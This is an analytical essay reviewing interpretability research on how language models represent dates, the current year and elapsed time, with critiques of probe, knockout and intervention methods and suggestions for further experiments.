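Storing years in order along a line might help a model reason about dates. Bhatia, Isa and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* with a benchmark of 15,000 questions. They started with 750 English questions about date arithmetic, time zones and the order of events, translated them into German, Chinese, Arabic and Hausa, and wrote each one in four date formats. Some formats used the Islamic or the Chinese lunar calendar.

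For each model and language, they measured how well linear probes could recover the parts of a date from the activations. They call this score temporal linearity. They then compared it with the model's accuracy on the benchmark. Their regression covers 19 models. If the correlations do too, their approximate 95 percent confidence intervals are:

| Language | Correlation between linearity and accuracy | Approximate interval |
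|---|---|---|
| English | 0.77 | 0.49 to 0.91 |
| Chinese | 0.75 | 0.45 to 0.90 |
| German | 0.44 | −0.02 to 0.75 |
| Arabic | 0.34 | −0.14 to 0.69 |
| Hausa | 0.10 | −0.37 to 0.53 |

In Hausa, how much a model's tokenizer broke up dates predicted accuracy much better. Tokenizers often split dates into pieces that don't match the day, month and year, and one tokenizer splits the Hausa month name "Oktoba" into three. More splitting went with lower accuracy at date arithmetic, with a correlation of −0.97 in Hausa and −0.89 in Arabic but only −0.17 in English. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that models are limited by how well they read the date in low-resource languages, and by how well they arrange dates internally in high-resource ones.

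The result for English is suggestive, but it doesn't show that representing dates linearly causes better reasoning. Better training may produce both. Bhatia and colleagues call their analysis correlational and say it doesn't rule out nonlinear structure. Their regression uses 285,000 answers and accounts for differences in overall ability between models. But linearity varies only between models and languages, so the answers provide far less evidence about it than 285,000 independent observations would.

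The negative result for Hausa is weak because its interval still includes a moderate correlation and the probes could detect only linear relationships. The year predicted accuracy better than the month or day, which Bhatia and colleagues take as a sign that models represent months and days less robustly. But if models store months on a circle, a linear probe would understate how well they represent months.

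The probes also used averaged activations for only 35 years, from 1990 to 2024, while each token has thousands of activations. With so few years, only scores on held-out years would be informative.

### How a year in the prompt selects a fact

Probes can show that activations contain dates, but not that the model uses them. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, studied directly how models use dates. They gave four models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, pairs of incomplete sentences that differed only in the year. For example, the correct completion of "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" is Real Madrid, while for 2020 it is Juventus. They kept only the pairs for which a model gave the right answer in both years.

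The researchers found two routes from the year to the answer. In the first, information about the year passes to the name's tokens in the early and middle layers. When they copied the activations at the name's last token from the 2010 run into the 2020 run, Real Madrid became more likely, Juventus became less likely, and the player's other clubs hardly changed. In the second, information about the year passes directly to the sentence's last token, and upper layers turn it into a prediction that favors one club. Transferring only this direct signal recovered between 37 and 49 percent of the difference between the two runs.

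The contributions of the two routes roughly add up. Among the questions where at least one route helped by itself, both did in 73 to 82 percent of cases. Blocking one route would therefore often leave the right answer in place, as happens when a model keeps duplicate copies of a year. The route through the name contributed 64 to 75 percent of the combined effect for questions about which office a person held, but only 20 to 46 percent for questions about sports teams.

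Two of their smaller results show how easily a search for "the year" could miss what matters:

- Niwa and colleagues estimated the general effect of changing the year from other people's names and added it to the activations at the queried name. This recovered at most about a quarter of the effect of copying the real activations. Most of what the year changes there is specific to the person, so a year probe trained across many names would look for the smaller part of it.
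- They removed what the final token reads from the name through the attention heads whose attention to the name changed most with the year. This changed the model's top answer in only 2 to 5 percent of prompts, which is less than removing comparable random heads did. The year mostly changes what the activations at the name contain, not which heads read them.

These results come from one English sentence pattern, which always starts with the year. If the year came after the name, the model's activations at the name's tokens couldn't depend on it.

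### Two current years in one model

A model also needs some estimate of the current year, if only to choose between "was" and "will be". *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, by researchers at Stanford, is the most thorough study of this estimate, and it reports both positive results and a failed search. It measures the estimate in two ways, by verb tense and by asking the model.

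#### The year implied by tense

The tense test gives a model the words "In 1960 there", or the same words with another year, and reads off the probabilities of five possible next words. The implied current year is the first year for which

P(is) + P(are) + P(will) > P(was) + P(were)

The researchers group the present with the future because English often uses the same forms for both. They are therefore testing for the boundary between past and non-past, not the one between future and non-future that Malotki described in Hopi.

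Across 13 base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions, the implied year was on average 0.85 years from the year in which the model's training data ended. An older method, which compares dated versions of the same documents and finds the date the model predicts best, was off by 2.71 years.

The average error needs a baseline too. The training data ended in 2020 for five models and in 2023 for the other eight, so guessing 2023 every time would be off by only 1.15 years on average. But the tense test gives 2019 or 2020 for every model in the older group and a year from 2021 to 2024 for every model in the newer one, so it does track the training data.

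This behavior might come from simple word statistics, which don't require a concept of the present. For the OLMo2 models, whose training data is public, the researchers counted how often each tense follows "In [year] there" in samples of that data. The counts imply a current year of 2020 for the first stage of training and 2024 for the second. The models' implied year also moved later, from 2021 to 2023 for the smaller model and from 2022 to 2024 for the larger one.

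The internal evidence goes further. Using distributed alignment search, which learns which part of the activations to exchange between two runs, the researchers found a single direction in OLMo2-7B that controls the tense. Exchanging the value along this direction at the year's last token, anywhere from layer 4 to layer 22, changed the verb as predicted. They also ran several controls. The table shows interchange intervention accuracy, the share of exchanges that gave the predicted tense:

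| Control | Layer 4 | Layer 10 | Layer 18 | Layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random direction | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| A network with random weights | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Values from words such as "summary" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| Values from numbers in arithmetic problems | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| The same prompt in capital letters | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.28 |

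The random direction scored 0.14 because the tense wasn't supposed to change in 14 percent of the pairs. The network with random weights failed even on those pairs, presumably because it never produces a sensible verb, so it is a less useful control than it looks.

The arithmetic problems are the most informative control. In the early layers, the number 1789 from a sum worked as well as the year 1789. The direction seems to carry something about the size of a four-digit number in those layers, and it becomes specific to time only in later ones.

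Even in the later layers, the direction may not encode the year itself. The output is either past or non-past, so a direction that encoded only which side of the boundary a year falls on would pass the test equally well. The years also ranged from 1000 to 4000, so if they were spread fairly evenly, very few were close to the boundary, and the test provides little evidence about how precisely the model locates the present.

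The researchers also tried two behavioral tests that don't state a year. One used prompts about 29 events, such as "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there". The OLMo2 models preferred the past tense throughout, even for events after their training data ended. In the other test, the researchers asked for the latest instance of something that recurs, such as the latest host of the Summer Olympics. Base models gave the answer that was current when their training data ended only 4 percent of the time and an older one 81 percent of the time.

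These failures show that the connection between a stated year and a tense doesn't extend to every way of referring to that year. They don't show that the models lack a current year, because the models may not know when the events took place, and a sentence that begins "During the protests, there" usually continues in the past tense.

#### The year a model states

Base models give inconsistent answers when asked directly for the year. Over ten prompts, the smaller OLMo2's answers averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years. After fine-tuning on examples of instructions and good answers, it gave 2023 every time.

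To find the source of this answer, the researchers changed the fine-tuning data. When they removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, the model still answered consistently, but with 2021. When they shifted all the years in the data by a fixed amount, the model's answer shifted too. Fine-tuning therefore seems to teach the model both to give a single answer and which answer to give.

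They then tried to change which year the models treat as current. One method was a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, reading "The current year is" followed by a target year. They tested every target from 1900 to 2250 on a version of the smaller OLMo2 that they had fine-tuned with such prompts. The stated year matched the target for 332 of the 351 targets (94.6 percent), and the implied year matched it for 6 (1.7 percent). Even those six matches may be partly coincidental, because the implied year stayed between 2019 and 2030 for every target.

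The gap is smaller in some other models:

| Model | Stated year matches the prompt | Implied year matches the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma3-4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma3-12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100% | 53.3% |

No model reliably changed both years, but Qwen3.5-27B came fairly close to using the prompt for tense as well. In Gemma3-4B, the tense followed the prompt more often than the stated year did.

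The other methods changed the weights of the smaller OLMo2, either by fine-tuning on shifted years or by editing a few layers directly. Each cell below gives the stated year and then the implied one:

| Target | System prompt | Fine-tuning on shifted years | Edit aimed at the stated year | Edit aimed at tense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988, 2022 | 1988, 2020 | 1988, 2023 | 2023, 1988 |
| 2041 | 2041, 2024 | 2041, 2040 | 2041, 2020 | 2023, 2041 |
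| 2223 | 2223, 2023 | 2223, 2022 | 2223, 2020 | 2022, 2223 |

#### The failed search

The researchers also looked for the part of OLMo2-7B that produces the stated year. They used knockouts, which set the output of an attention step or of the step after it to zero, for one token and five layers at a time. They tested four kinds of prompt: "What is the current year?", "Current year:", "What is the date today?" and "Date today:". Each kind had ten versions with different examples in front. They measured how much each knockout changed the model's preference for its top choice of first three digits, such as "202".

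The results were similar across the ten versions of each prompt but differed between the four kinds of prompt. Knocking out the first token often had the largest effect, even when it had nothing to do with time, probably because many attention heads attend to the first token by default. The researchers found no set of tokens and layers that mattered for all four kinds, whereas the year tokens clearly mattered in the tense task. They concluded that the stated year lacks a consistent mechanism and doesn't depend on the same pathway as tense.

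This result has at least three possible explanations. OLMo2 may have no single representation of the current year, it may have several partial ones, or the search may have missed a representation that exists.

#### No single representation

If one internal year determined both the tense and the stated answer, changing that year should change both. No intervention the researchers tried changed both across the whole range of targets.

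The weight edits are weaker evidence than they seem. Each changed one year and left the other almost where it was, but this could have happened even if the model also had a central representation of the year. The edits may have changed the model's answers without changing its idea of the present. The edit for tense trained the model on the right tense for most of the years between the old and new current year, one by one, and the edit for the stated year taught it a new ending for "The current year is".

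The fine-tuning results are harder to reconcile with a single representation. Shifting the years in the fine-tuning data by 200 moved the stated year to 2223 and left the implied year at 2022. The two years also appear at different stages of training, since the implied year is already stable before fine-tuning and the stated year isn't. (The target of 2041 is an exception, because there the implied year moved to 2040. The shifted data contained sentences that paired later years with the past tense, and these may have been enough to move a nearby boundary.)

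#### Several partial representations

A model could also have several mechanisms that each cover part of what we mean by the current year. The tense results fit this well, since the boundary between past and non-past works for stated years but not for named events. Similarly, Niwa and colleagues found that two routes work in parallel for years in prompts, and how much each contributes depends on the question.

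It is less clear whether the stated year itself has several sources. The knockouts suggest that it does, because different tokens and layers mattered for different wordings. But the edit aimed at the stated year suggests a more unified source. The researchers changed one layer, using prompts that ended in "The current year is", and then tested the model with ten other wordings. The average stated year matched the target exactly for all eight targets, although a few wordings produced no year for some targets. This shows that a change in one place can control the answer to many different questions, which would be surprising if each wording had its own mechanism. It doesn't prove that the model normally keeps the year in that layer. The two results may not conflict, because the edit was on the smaller OLMo2 and the knockouts were on the larger one.

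#### A search that missed it

The search for the stated year was much weaker than the search for tense. The researchers used distributed alignment search for tense but report only knockouts for the stated year, and knockouts can't separate the year from whatever else a step contributes.

The comparison between the two tasks is also uneven. The model can't choose the tense after "In 1960 there" without using the year, so the year's tokens were bound to matter, whereas "What is the current year?" contains no year. Neither prompt contains the current year, which affects tense only by setting the point where the past gives way to the future. That point depends on the model's weights. The direction the researchers found carries information about the year in the prompt, or about which side of that point it falls on, and nobody has located a representation of the current year in either task.

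Several other features of the search could have hidden a shared mechanism:

- The prompts about today's date came with dated historical events as examples, while the prompts about the current year came with months and weekdays. Some of the differences between them may therefore come from the examples.
- If a model keeps the year at two tokens, knocking out one at a time may have little effect.
- The researchers refer to the model simply as OLMo2-7B, the name they also use for the base model. If they did use the base model, they were searching before fine-tuning had given it a settled answer.
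- There was no positive control. A researcher could ask for the capital of France in four different wordings and see whether knockouts find the same tokens and layers each time. If they don't, the inconsistent results for the year are what we should expect from the method.

The three readings are compatible. OLMo2 could have one mechanism for tense and another for stating the year, with the knockouts missing the second. There is fairly good evidence, at least for the smaller OLMo2, that no single state controls both tense and the stated year, but only weak evidence that the stated year has no consistent mechanism of its own.

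An interchange intervention could test this directly. We could run a fine-tuned model with a system prompt naming 1988 and again with one naming 2041, then use distributed alignment search to learn which direction in the activations to exchange between the runs so that the stated year changes. If the direction learned from one wording also worked for the other three, it would mean that the knockouts had missed a shared mechanism. If it also changed the tense, the case for two separate years would be much weaker. The tense test would work best on a model whose tense often follows the prompt, such as Qwen3.5-27B, because a direction that carries the prompt's year can hardly change the tense in a model where the prompt doesn't affect it.

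### Elapsed time

None of these studies tests whether a model registers time passing. A language model computes only while it reads or writes, so it has nothing like the experience of waiting for a reply. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, propose that models might instead use the amount of text as a clock:

time in seconds = number of tokens × seconds per token

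If a model writes 50 tokens a second, a reply of 1,000 tokens takes 20 seconds.

Their main test is behavioral. They showed six models 300 pairs of replies of very different lengths and asked which reply had taken longer to write. In some versions they added token counts or timestamps. In others they added misleading timestamps, which gave the longer reply the shorter time. The right answer then followed the timestamps instead of the length. These are the percentages of correct answers for three of the models:

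| Information given | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.3-70B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies only | 66.8 | 91.3 | 91.5 |
| Replies and token counts | 92.7 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Accurate timestamps | 80.9 | 93.5 | 99.3 |
| Misleading timestamps | 26.8 | 74.0 | 99.2 |
| Misleading timestamps and token counts | 12.9 | 40.1 | 99.1 |

QwQ-32B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, handled the conflict almost perfectly. The smallest model scored 12.9 percent, far below the 50 percent expected from guessing, so its score doesn't show that it had no concept of duration. It ignored the recorded times and chose the longer text about 87 percent of the time, and would have scored well on a test of whether it links text length with duration.

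Wang and colleagues conclude that language models can perceive the passage of time to different degrees. This seems too strong for a test in which the model compares two finished texts. Anyone who knows that long replies take longer to write could pass it without perceiving time. They also report that models give shorter answers without losing accuracy when a user says they are in a hurry, and that models adapt to growing time pressure in a navigation game. Both results show that models respond sensibly to information about time, but models could do this by following the prompt's wording.

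Researchers who probe a model for elapsed time need to specify which kind of time they mean. The text contains all the information needed to track the number of tokens so far, so a failed probe for that number could be evidence about what the model represents. The number of seconds also depends on the speed of the hardware, which the model normally can't observe. The time a user spends on a message is even harder to infer, because someone can paste a long passage in a second or think for ten minutes about one line. Without timestamps or other clues in the text, the activations contain almost no information about that delay, so a probe for it would fail on any model, even one that understands time very well.
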